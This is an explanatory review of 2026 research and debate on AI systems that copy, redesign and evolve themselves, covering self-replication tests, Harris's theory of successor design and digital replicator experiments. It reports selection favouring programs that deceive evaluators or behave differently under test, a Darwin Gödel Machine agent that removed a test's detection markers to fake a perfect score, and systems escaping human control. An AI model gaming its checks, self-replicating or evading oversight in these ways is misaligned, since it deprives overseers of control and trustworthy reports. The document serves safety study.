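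Boudry and Friederich consider the last two rows the most important. They think deliberate selection matters more than deliberate variation, so they define domestication by who controls reproduction. Dog breeders, for example, could not design mutations, but they got the dogs they wanted by deciding which ones had puppies. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

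Competition need not make a technology less safe either. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish accidents. This is a good counterexample to the idea that competition always rewards recklessness, but it is less reassuring about harms that customers can't see or that fall on someone else.

Their treatment of inheritance from many sources is less convincing. They argue that natural selection weakens when improvements spread between lineages, but bacteria often exchange genes and still readily evolve resistance to antibiotics. In such cases, selection acts on the gene that moves between lineages. A piece of code that many AI systems borrow could spread in the same way, even if none of those systems had a clear line of descent.

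Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision, which they call "going feral", would be very dangerous. But they think that even then, intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection.

### Why designed evolution could be faster

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew the opposite conclusion from much the same features. In *Evolvable AI*, they warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The Brighter Side of News article *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes three reasons they give for expecting such systems to evolve faster than organisms.

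The first is that AI systems could inherit what their parents learned. In von Neumann's machine, changes to the parent's body do not reach the description, so the offspring start afresh. A program could write what it has learned into its own description. If all 1,000 self-copying programs learn to avoid unreliable machines, and so copy themselves 5% faster, their offspring can all have this advantage in the next generation. A random mutation with the same advantage, starting in one copy, would need about 280 generations to take over. (Wrong lessons would spread just as quickly.)

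AI systems could also exchange components. Developers already combine the weights of different models and share adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change what a model does. If the 1,000 programs can exchange parts, improvements from different lineages can be combined in one program instead of competing, as they do in an asexual population.

Finally, a language model could work out what function it needs and find or write the code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about the paper, suggests that such systems could learn how much randomness to combine with directed change. That might correct the problem Clune and colleagues found in Avida, where selection kept mutation rates too low. However, a system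 that chose a higher rate could still lose to its rivals before it saw the gains.

All three mechanisms work mainly through the transmission term in Price's equation. This gives some support to both Boudry and Friederich's view that the process is less Darwinian and Müller and colleagues' view that it is faster, but being less Darwinian does not necessarily make it safer.

### Breeders and ecosystems

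Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder settings, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, where success depends on whatever helps a system persist and spread in an open environment. The 1,000 programs are in a breeder setting if their owner scores them and decides which to copy, and in an ecosystem if they may copy themselves to any machine that accepts them. Ray's Tierra was also an ecosystem, although a sealed one, and parasites soon appeared in it.

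They consider the breeder setting less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at opening gates, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could also help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that human control over the reproduction of AI systems needs to be "absolute and complete". Anything less, according to the release, will favor the systems that are best at escaping, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

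How serious this is depends on where new variants come from. Suppose that each of 1,000 programs makes five copies of itself and then stops, and that a defender deletes 90% of the copies. The population halves every generation and makes about 10,000 copies before it dies out. A variant that loses only half its copies to the defender would average 2.5 surviving copies and spread. If such variants arise by chance in one copy in a million, the chance that any will appear is about 1%. With 100 million programs at the start, about 1,000 such variants would appear.

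A defender with imperfect methods therefore has a good chance of eliminating a small population of programs that vary blindly. That chance may be much worse if the programs can work out why their copies disappear and redesign them. Demanding perfect control is excessive for small populations that vary blindly, but much more reasonable for systems that can design.

### The exchange with Boudry

Boudry replied in an essay and then in a shorter letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published *Evolvable AI*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. They had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that its agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose, which makes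 it a breeder setting. This is right, and it applies to most evolutionary searches that use language models.

Boudry also grants that evolutionary methods often beat deliberate design on problems with too many combinations to calculate. This may overstate their advantage in current systems, because Gideoni and his coauthors found that a language model that simply revised its own work often did as well as a purpose-built evolutionary search.

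The dispute is harder to settle when nobody is in overall charge. Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. A company may select for obedience, while a platform that uses its model may select for holding people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry thinks this still resembles dog breeding, in which thousands of people made their own choices and produced very different dogs. He argues that having so many breeders makes AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type.

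Boudry gives chess computers as an example of intelligence that doesn't undermine control, since they now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program's skill applies only to chess, whereas a coding agent learns to run commands and change software, skills that directly affect whether someone can restrict it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered in July that even a breeder can fail. As AI systems become more complicated, people will have to judge them by their behavior rather than their inner workings, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A program that passes all 1,000 tests it is given could still fail about three times in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 copies each performing 1,000 tasks a day could fail up to 3,000 times a day.

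Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals and plants by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but it doesn't show that the method is safe enough for replicators. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that breeders' potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. People could throw away the potatoes, but if the rare failure is a program that starts copying itself without permission, one undetected case can become many.

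Testing does not automatically select for programs that hide their faults. An antibiotic leaves only resistant bacteria, but faultless programs also survive a behavioral test. A hidden fault spreads at their expense only if it improves the score, as when skipping a safety check that the test does not cover makes a program faster. Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception lowers a model's fitness, but only when the companies notice it.

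Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle leaves out the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology. He still supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

### From a distinction to a measurement

Neither side gives a regulator a way to tell when a breeder setting has become an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore suggest examining five properties of an AI system and its surroundings:

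- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without a person;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- how those inherited parts can change;
- what rewards or pressures make some versions more common;
- what access it has to outside computers, services or machines.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but a control program decides when to create a new agent, and the agents run in isolation. An assessment based only on how well the agents write code would miss this difference. Rana and Singh instead ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They want developers to record the descent of things such as prompts, memories and combined models. They would also make release conditional on rules such as bans on unsupervised self-deployment and on acquiring cloud computing without human involvement.

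Most of these thresholds are yes-or-no rules that prohibit certain behavior but don't measure how strongly a system could evolve. Yudkowsky's condition that inheritance stay accurate over many generations suggests one useful measurement, the share of a parent's advantage over its competitors that its offspring keep. After ten generations, only about a third of the original advantage remains if each generation keeps 90% of it, compared with about 99% if each keeps 99.9%. The records of descent that Rana and Singh propose could help estimate this share.

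The evidence on their first property was changing quickly. Earlier tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the component tasks. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman thought that small models might be able to replicate on ordinary internet-connected devices within months, perhaps doubling in number over days. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. According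 to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments did not show self-replication.

Even complete self-replication would not by itself be evolution, because exact copies do not vary. But Zhou and Freeman expect that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. If it passed on what it learned, its lineage would gain heritable variation without any copying errors.

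### Do designers or selection set the direction?

Price's equation can show what happens when designers supply the variants and the environment determines which ones spread. Suppose programs spend an average of half their time sorting mail and the rest copying themselves. In every generation, designers raise each program's sorting time by two percentage points. But each additional percentage point reduces the number of copies a program makes by 0.5% of the average.

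The transmission term is then +2 points per generation, and the selection term is −0.005 times the variance in sorting time among the programs. If the standard deviation is 10 points, selection lowers the average by 0.5 points, so the average still rises by 1.5. At 20 points, selection lowers it by 2 and cancels the designers' improvement. Above that, the programs sort less mail in every generation, even though every change the designers make is meant to have them sort more. Releasing more varied programs therefore shifts control from the designers to the environment.

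Designers may also disagree. Suppose 99% of the programs belong to a lineage whose designers care only about mail, and 1% to a lineage whose designers want it to spread and have made it produce 10% more copies per generation. After 50 generations, the second lineage makes up about 54% of the population. No program changed at random, and each designer got the program they wanted, but selection determined whose aims prevailed.

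The weakness in Boudry's comparison with many dog breeders is that each dog reproduces only when its breeder allows it. The breeders' different tastes do produce variety, but no breed can take over the kennels of people who don't want it. If programs can copy themselves freely, the average designer's taste matters much less than the most extreme designer's. If each of 1,000 independent designers has a 1% chance of building a program designed to spread, at least one will almost certainly do so.

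It also does not help much that intelligent AI systems could plan their own evolution, as Boudry and Friederich expect, because a system can design its descendants without controlling how they fare against those of other systems. Harris's formal theory covers this case, in which AI systems design their successors and compete for computing power.

The number of generations also matters. A company that replaces its model twice a year would take 25 years to go through 50 generations. Its engineers could change their aims many times in that period, so design probably influences its models far more than selection does. Programs that copy themselves every hour would go through 50 generations in about two days. But their owner can prevent selection between lineages by giving each one a fixed share of the machines, whatever its copying speed, and the designers can keep improving all of them.

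## April 2026: a mathematical theory of AI systems that design their successors

Giving every lineage a fixed share of the machines also means that people can't reward the better ones with a larger share. Harris, of University College London, worked out that even when people do reward better lineages, a population of AI systems that design their own successors can get steadily worse. Whether it does depends partly on how well the systems design and partly on whether good versions survive unchanged.

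### Programs on an endless tree

The usual model of biological evolution has a finite list of types, each with a fitness, and a table of the probabilities that a parent of one type has an offspring of another. Mutations are roughly reversible, so the population settles into a steady mixture. Suppose a plain type has 2 offspring, a fast type has 3, and one offspring in ten switches type, in either direction. Whatever the starting mixture, the fast type's share settles at about 76% and average fitness at about 2.76. At that point, selection raises average fitness in each generation by as much as mutation lowers it.

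Harris doubts that self-designing programs would settle like this. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, and a single redesign can produce a program that has little in common with its parent. So the chance of returning to an earlier program is practically zero. Harris therefore models the programs as an endless tree, in which each program branches into the successors it might propose and no branch leads back.

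Each program proposes its possible successors with fixed probabilities. People cannot set these probabilities, which follow from the program's code and the computer that runs it. They set the fitness instead, by allocating computing resources. A program that often crashes before finishing a successor has a lower fitness, and one that never finishes has a fitness of zero. At every step, a new generation replaces the old one completely. (A program may propose an exact copy of itself, which the model counts as a new program with the same fitness.)

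Self-design alone does not guarantee improvement. In the simplest tree, which has a single branch, every program has only one possible successor, and the fitnesses could be 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on towards zero. All the programs running at any time are identical, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero and nothing stops the decline.

A program might design a successor worse than itself because it has a wrong model of what makes programs good. Harris adds that a temporary drop in fitness may be a necessary step towards long-term success. On a single branch, nobody can tell which of these is happening until later, when the earlier, better version is gone.

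### Judging a program by its descendants

Harris measures long-run success by how fast a program's whole lineage grows. Start with one copy of a program, and let $\bar f(s)$ be the average fitness of its descendants after $s$ generations, so that $\bar f(0)$ is the program's own fitness. After $t$ generations, the size of the lineage is

$$Z(t)=\bar f(0)\times\bar f(1)\times\cdots\times\bar f(t-1)$$

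The lineage exponent is the typical growth factor per generation in the long run:

$$g=\lim_{t\to\infty}Z(t)^{1/t}$$

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. B's lineage is ahead by 4 to 3 after three generations and by 512 to 3 after ten. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. A program's own fitness is only one factor in a product that grows longer with each generation, so in the long run it matters much less than whether its descendants keep designing good programs.

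The formula takes the ordinary average of fitness within each generation, then multiplies these averages across generations. One excellent successor can therefore make up for many failures in the same generation, but a single generation with an average of zero ends the lineage. This makes bold changes much safer when different copies try different ones. If ten successors each try a different redesign, and one has a fitness of 20 while the other nine have a fitness of zero, average fitness is 2 and the lineage doubles. If all ten had adopted the same redesign, with a 10% chance that it worked, the lineage would probably have died out.

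An exponent can fall from parent to child but can never rise, because the parent's lineage includes the child's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below the founder's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. (Some programs have no single exponent. If a lineage's fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in periods that rapidly get longer, its typical growth factor never settles, and Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent instead.)

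Real searches can show the difference between a program's score and its lineage's success. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) traces the descent of programs in an evolutionary search on a hard programming problem. One initial program scored 17.83, higher than two of the others, but its three descendants scored 17.47, 17.47 and 28.74, while other lineages eventually passed 92. Three descendants are too few to show that the lineage could not have reached high scores, especially since the search gives more attempts to lineages that look promising. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to estimate a lineage's potential early from the pass rate of the whole lineage.

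### A designer that only guesses

In another of Harris's examples, each program has two possible successors, one better and one worse, and proposes each with a probability of 50%. The founder has a fitness of 1. The first redesign raises or lowers fitness by 0.5, the second by 0.25, and each later one by half as much as the one before. No program reaches a fitness of 2, but a lineage that improves with every redesign gets arbitrarily close to 2.

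| Generation | Fitness of the programs | Share descended from the better first successor | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 or 1.75 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 3 | Eight values from 0.125 to 1.875 | 90% | 1.45 |

Here the designers are no better than chance. The average successor is as fit as its parent, so the transmission term in Price's equation is zero and any gain in average fitness comes from selection. The first step brings no gain because there is only one founder, and so no variation to select from. After that, the gain in each step is the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which is 0.25/1 = 0.25 in the second step and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 in the third. If people gave every program the same resources, average fitness would stay at 1.

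A better designer would speed this up. If the programs chose the better successor 60% of the time, average fitness would be 1, 1.1, 1.37 and 1.55. If they always chose it, fitness would reach 1.875 by generation 3 without any selection. The long-run limit is 2 in all these cases, and it would still be 2 if the programs chose the worse successor 90% of the time. Bad design has little long-run effect in this example because the redesigns get smaller, so late mistakes do almost no harm. If a program can still ruin itself in its hundredth redesign, selection alone may not be enough.

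### Two ways of keeping good versions

Harris considers two conditions that provide this help. The weaker one, η-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a successor no worse than itself. A program could meet this condition by proposing an exact copy of itself with probability η.

This gives a lower bound on long-run growth. Let $f^*$ be the highest fitness among reachable programs, or the limit their fitness approaches if none attains it. Some program on the tree has a fitness close to $f^*$. Those of its descendants that come from an unbroken line of successors, each at least as fit as its parent, multiply in number by at least about $\eta f^*$ in each generation. The geometric mean of the population's average fitness over the generations therefore cannot stay below $\eta f^*$ in the long run.

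With $f^*$ = 3, the floor is 2.7 if η = 0.9 but only 0.3 if η = 0.1. The condition also doesn't make average fitness converge. Harris describes a main line of programs with a fitness of 1, which produces useless side branches in one generation and mediocre ones in the next. If η is 0.5 and the mediocre branches have a fitness of 0.5, the population's average fitness alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. The geometric mean is 0.5, which equals the guaranteed floor, so the guarantee cannot be any stronger.

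The weakness of η-preservation is that a copy can redesign its own successors. Suppose a program with a fitness of 3 makes an exact copy one time in ten, and its copies do the same. Each generation then has 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 times as many exact copies as the last, so the good version soon disappears unless the redesigns happen to be good too.

Harris's stronger condition, η-locking, prevents this. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only locked copies. The factor of 0.1 now applies to the lineage only once. After ten generations, one original program has about 5,900 locked descendants of this kind, whereas the unlocked chain of exact copies has shrunk to 0.000006 of a copy.

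If η-locking holds and reachable fitness is bounded, average fitness converges to $f^*$. To see why, let $f^*$ be 3 and η be 0.1, and call a program good if it is locked and its fitness is above 2.9. Programs with fitness arbitrarily close to 3 are reachable, so some program has a fitness of, say, 2.95. Its locked copies multiply by 2.95 each generation.

All the other programs together multiply by at most 2.9. Those with a fitness of 2.9 or less leave at most 2.9 successors each. The rest have a fitness above 2.9 but are not locked. They can leave up to 3 successors each, but at least a tenth of these are good locked copies, so at most 2.7 remain in the other group. The good programs therefore grow faster than all the others combined, and they never have bad successors, so their share approaches 100%. The same argument works for any other threshold below 3, such as 2.99.

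The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. If the good copies start as one in a million and multiply by 2.95 per generation while the others multiply by 2.9, they could need about 800 generations to become half the population. Someone also has to find the good design before it can spread.

The argument relies on unlocked programs having at most 3 successors, so it fails if fitness has no upper bound. A new program can then be so fit that its descendants, including the bad ones, outnumber everything that came before. Suppose that in each generation the best program makes 10% of its successors locked copies and 10% an enormously better program, while the other 80% are useless. Average fitness grows without limit, yet about 80% of the population is always useless. Harris could not determine whether average fitness must keep growing in the unbounded case or can repeatedly fall back to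 low values.

Because people set fitness in this model, an owner can avoid this problem by capping the computing power that any program's successors receive. But selection would no longer favor one program over another once both had reached the cap.

### What locked copies make affordable

The convergence theorem holds whether the programs propose successors after careful analysis or at random, as long as they also make enough locked copies. Their design skill affects how soon the population improves and which programs it can reach.

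Random change has a modest role alongside design. Design alone may be unable to reach programs that depend on an option designers overlook. Adding a small probability of random edits can only enlarge the set of reachable programs. If the owner keeps making locked copies, random edits therefore cannot lower the fitness that the population eventually approaches, and may raise it. However, "reachable" includes programs that would take longer than the age of the universe to find, so the theorem does not guarantee that random edits will help by any particular date.

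Locked copies also limit the damage from failed experiments, because they cannot accumulate harmful mutations through Muller's ratchet. An unlocked line can lose fitness while crossing a fitness valley, and if it never reaches a fitter design, the locked copies still have the original.

But the locked copies may eliminate the experimental ones if the two compete. If one successor in ten is locked and all programs are equally fit, the share of programs that can still change falls by 10% each generation, to about 1 in 1,000 after 66 generations. The unlocked programs would have to be about 11% fitter to grow as fast as the locked copies. Harris proves that, when fitness is bounded, the locked share approaches 100%.

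This causes no trouble in the model because its equations track average shares, which can shrink to a billionth of a copy and still produce the next improvement. In a real population of 1,000, the last unlocked program can disappear by chance, ending all improvement. Something similar happened in the Avida contests, where programs that never mutated always eliminated those that did. Hintze expects that any replicator able to copy itself perfectly would do so and then stop evolving.

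The owner could fix this by storing the locked copies instead of running them all, or by reserving some machines for programs that can still change. Reserving 100 of the 1,000 machines for experiments would reduce output by at most a tenth, even if every experiment failed. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly keeps old versions available without crowding out new ones.

A reserve of good copies doesn't protect against a variant that does irreversible harm. Harris proves that if usefulness depends on fitness in a continuous and bounded way, average usefulness converges along with fitness. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, expected usefulness may be terrible even when nearly all programs are excellent. Locked copies therefore make random edits acceptable when a failed variant only wastes some computing power, but not when it might escape.

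### Selection for deceiving the evaluator

So far, higher fitness has been good news for the owner. Harris also considers evaluators who reward programs partly for real ability and partly for successful deception. Fitness is then the sum

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

where $f_C$ comes from capability and $f_D$ from making people overestimate the program. In the model, successors inherit and change the two traits independently. With η-locking and bounded fitness, the population converges to the highest reachable total, which it can have only if both parts are at their highest. Selection therefore maximizes deception as well as capability.

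Suppose real work can earn a mail-sorting program up to 10 units of computing power, and flattering reports about its work can earn up to 5 more. Programs that earn the full 10 for their work still differ in their reports, and those that earn 15 will replace those that earn 10. This could happen without any program wanting to deceive, because random edits to the wording of the reports would be enough if people rewarded the results.

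The claim that both traits reach their maximum depends heavily on the assumption that they are independent. If writing flattering reports took time away from sorting, selection would favor the combination that earned the most, which might involve less deception or less sorting. Either way, between two equally capable programs, selection favors the one that the evaluator overrates.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of on human judgment. For example, the owner could count how many letters each program sorts correctly in a test with known answers. Harris acknowledges that programs may still score well without being useful, but such criteria would remove the reward for deceiving people.

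Automatic tests also have blind spots. In their survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that even an evaluator that never changes can distort selection if it is biased. If people revise the evaluator using programs it has already selected, its blind spots may get worse. In one test of the Darwin Gödel Machine, scored without a human evaluator, an agent was supposed to stop falsely reporting that it had used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such reports.

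### Programs that react to one another

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or exchange code, and they don't change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people. Exchanging code could combine improvements from different branches, which a tree cannot represent. Deception could get worse if programs reacted to people, since a program might learn what a particular evaluator likes and design its successors accordingly. Its lineage exponent would then depend on the evaluator.

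A literature search in early December 2026 found no published response to Harris's theory. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) doesn't discuss Harris, but it develops a separate theory that fills one of the gaps in Harris's. In Lo and Zhao's theory, programs can choose how many variants to test before producing a successor.

In Lo and Zhao's model, each program chooses between two actions. Only one action leads to offspring in each generation, and it is the same one for every program. A lineage therefore grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's probability of success. In the main example, this probability changes from 40% to 60% for one action, and one program in 10,000 already has the new best behavior. Lo and Zhao calculated how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth caused by wrong behavior.

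With selection alone, this takes about 145 generations. If programs also learn, and their successors inherit a tenth of the necessary correction in each generation, it takes about 22. Testing one variant per generation as well reduces this to about 6, and testing ten reduces it to about 4, so the first variant helps far more than the next nine. Lo and Zhao find that when each test uses a lot of resources, programs should test fewer variants on harder problems, because each variant helps less.

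These figures are weak evidence that design beats blind variation. The population that relies on selection has no mutation, so it improves only as a rare type spreads. The tested variants always move in the right direction and differ only in how far they go, so design is bound to do well.

Lo and Zhao's more useful result is about designers with the wrong target. Suppose the evaluator's tests reward choosing the action 55% of the time, when 60% is best. Testing more variants only gets the programs to 55% sooner, and their scores keep improving while a real loss remains. The population can still recover because the rare lineage that already had the right behavior never changes, so it acts as what Harris calls a locked copy.

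This recovery is very slow when the target is nearly right. At 55%, the programs grow only about 0.5% more slowly per generation than the unchanged lineage. Starting from one in 10,000, that lineage would need about 1,800 generations to make up half the population. The lineage also recovers only because reproduction in this model depends on real results. If the evaluator's scores decided which programs reproduced, as they can in Harris's model, selection would favor the programs at 55%, and locking would preserve the mistake.

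## July to November 2026: experiments with programs and language models that copy themselves

The theories of Harris and of Lo and Zhao start with programs that can already reproduce. Between July and November 2026, several groups published experiments on real self-copying programs. Some of these programs arose from random code, and an AI model designed others.

### Replicators from random code

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that replicators can arise without a designer. Each run started with about 131,000 random programs, each 64 bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) long. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, so one would occasionally copy part of itself over its partner. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over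 in 40% of runs.

Replicators took over sooner at higher mutation rates, but they took over about as often with no mutation at all. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly from programs rewriting one another rather than from random mutation. However, they could detect a replicator only after its copies had taken over, and most replicators probably vanish before that. When they added one hand-written replicator to a random population, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

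*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, used a test that recognizes a single replicator, whether or not it spreads. Interacting programs produced about one replicator for every 5 million programs tested. The table shows how many tests it took to find a replicator when programs changed randomly and never interacted.

| How the computer picks each new byte | Tests per replicator, with entirely new programs | Tests per replicator, changing 1% of bytes at a time |
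|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| As often as interacting programs write each value | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half commands, half values that do nothing | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the commands | 94,000 | 990,000 |

Random change does worse than interaction when every byte value is equally likely, but much better when someone tunes the odds. The tuning used only two facts. Most byte values do nothing, so it helps to choose commands more often. The number 64 is also useful, because it can set the distance between where a program reads and where it writes, and each program is 64 bytes long. Using both facts made the search for new programs about 300 times as efficient. Knierim and colleagues call the tuned process random mutation, but it is partly directed, because people chose the odds using what they knew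 about the language.

Testing entirely new programs worked better than making small changes to existing ones because, before the first replicator appears, selection cannot favor programs that are nearly replicators. Changing 1% of bytes at a time also leaves about half of the programs identical to the ones the computer has just tested.

Random change alone can produce a replicator but cannot spread it, because a program can only copy itself onto another program it interacts with. Evolution therefore still requires interaction, even if interaction is a mediocre way of finding the first replicator.

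Chance also fails when the shortest possible replicator is long. In one of the languages that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In another, the shortest replicator that the researchers managed to write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and none ever arose by chance in either version. The odds of hitting on a particular 25-byte program at random are about 1 in 10^60, though other programs of that length might work too.

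### Copying and useful work in the same program

Owners usually want replicators that do something besides copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate. Programs that calculated it correctly got to interact more often, but they still had to copy themselves with their own code.

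At first, copying and calculating competed for space. The earliest replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and as they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate, so the number of solved formulas fell. Later, a type of replicator appeared that needed only a few bytes for copying. It took over even in populations without formulas, because mutations were less likely to break it. But it took over faster when the researchers rewarded calculation, because the free bytes could hold the code for calculating.

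The harder formulas needed some contact between groups. In the standard setup, 5% of interactions were with a program from anywhere in the population. Without this contact, the groups solved only the linear formulas, and with ten times as much, they did worse on the hard ones. Even when the researchers ran a separate population for each formula, each as large as all 32 groups together, they got solutions to at most the 15 easiest. The standard setup resembles Wright's scheme of partly isolated groups, except that its groups also had different goals, so a solution to an easy formula could become the starting point for a harder one.

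The researchers also tried a version in which the computer copied the programs exactly and automatically. These programs solved more of the harder formulas because they could use all 32 bytes for calculating and no mutation could damage the copying. This is a good argument for designing the copying and varying only the rest if the owner cares about the work the programs do.

Some programs also evolved to behave differently during tests. Slow calculation reduced a program's chances of interacting, so many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. A minority stopped early only when they were being tested. They could do so because one of the computer's storage slots usually held a nonzero number during a test and always held zero during an interaction. The difference was harmless here, but it shows that blind variation and selection can produce programs that behave differently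 when tested.

### Language models that recite their own description

Exact copies of a language model's weights would not vary, so Hintze tested ways of reproducing that allow errors. In the first, each model passes on a text that is used in two ways, like the description in von Neumann's machine. The computer runs the text as a program to train a new model, and the new model learns to recite it. Any mistakes in the recital are mutations. The work took place in a sealed environment with no network access. These models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, and most could do little except recite.

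Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first replicator, so it did not arise by evolution. Hintze then asked other language models to write one, in conversations of up to five rounds. Five of nine leading models and two of seven mid-sized ones succeeded, but none of 18 smaller ones did. The smallest model that succeeded had 27 billion weights. The shortest replicator any of them wrote has 1,033 characters, which is far too long for random search to find.

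Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring of the first replicator were exact copies. The other 17 had errors, all of them fatal, much as Drexler's argument about designed machines would predict. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, to the text, errors in the comments did no harm. One replicator with such an error passed it on to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those offspring passed it on to all 20 of its own.

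### Selection repairs a poor copier

Hintze started a population of 100 with a replicator whose copy fidelity was only 5.5%, so that selection would have something to improve. Hintze had spread the training settings over many lines of text, so damage to one line changed a setting slightly instead of stopping the program. Each replicator had the same compute budget and could use whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring.

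The original replicator could make 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 would be exact copies. A type needs one exact copy per generation to maintain itself, so this was barely enough, and for three generations only 7 to 12 of the 100 replicators worked. The population then recovered because of two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which disabled the settings on either side of it. The first mutation happened to make the model slightly larger, and the second happened to make it learn faster. After 16 generations, copy fidelity was 92% and all working replicators carried both mutations.

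The first mutation made copying use more resources. Its carrier could produce only 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of them were exact copies, compared with 2 of the original's 24. In an earlier run, Hintze had selected only for copying with fewer resources. A mutant that hardly trained its model supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

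Selection clearly works on these replicators, but the test was easy because the researcher had deliberately chosen bad settings. An engineer would probably have noticed immediately that the model learned too slowly. Opus 5.5's first replicator already had a copy fidelity of about 72%, and two of the other language models included a step in their designs to reduce copying errors.

### Varying one part while the rest drifts

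Hintze next followed single lineages, in which one offspring replaced its parent at every step. One lineage carried a controller for a simple game in which the player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player has a blind spot, so it has to remember what it just saw. The controller is a table of 64 entries, each with 12 options, so about 10^69 different tables are possible.

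The replicator trained each new model to predict these 64 entries with low confidence and everything else with high confidence. An offspring therefore differed from its parent in about four of these entries, and 16 of 20 offspring matched their parent everywhere else. Hintze compares this to the contingency loci of bacteria. If the whole text had varied at the same rate, each copy would have had more than 200 errors and almost none would have worked.

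The first controller was no better than a random one. After eight steps the lineage had passed the best score possible without memory, and at step 107 it played perfectly. This took about 2,100 offspring and 1.25 hours on one GPU. Blind variation worked well here, but only because someone had chosen which 64 characters to vary and had a quick, accurate way to score the results.

The language model contributed no understanding of the game. A simple program that mutated the table directly improved about as fast. So using a language model as the replicator doesn't make the variation intelligent unless the model also reasons about what to change.

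Meanwhile, the parts that Hintze did not select got worse. An early mutation made many copies take twice as much computation. Another, at step 97, damaged the code that varied the controller, and that code could no longer produce 3 of the 12 options. The lineage still reached a perfect score, but a different task might have required those options. This is another reason for an owner to keep the limits on random change out of what the programs inherit.

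Two other lineages carried content that played no part in selection. One had a short story in its text, and selection favored copying that was accurate and used few resources. The resources needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the model lost a component it didn't need for reciting. The story shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, since a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy. The other lineage carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

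### Populations that stopped mutating

Hintze also tried copying the weights directly and changing a few at random, which takes less computation than training a new model for every offspring. Here offspring inherit the weights, and the text that a model recites is the program that copies and mutates them. The text also contains a controller for the same block-catching game.

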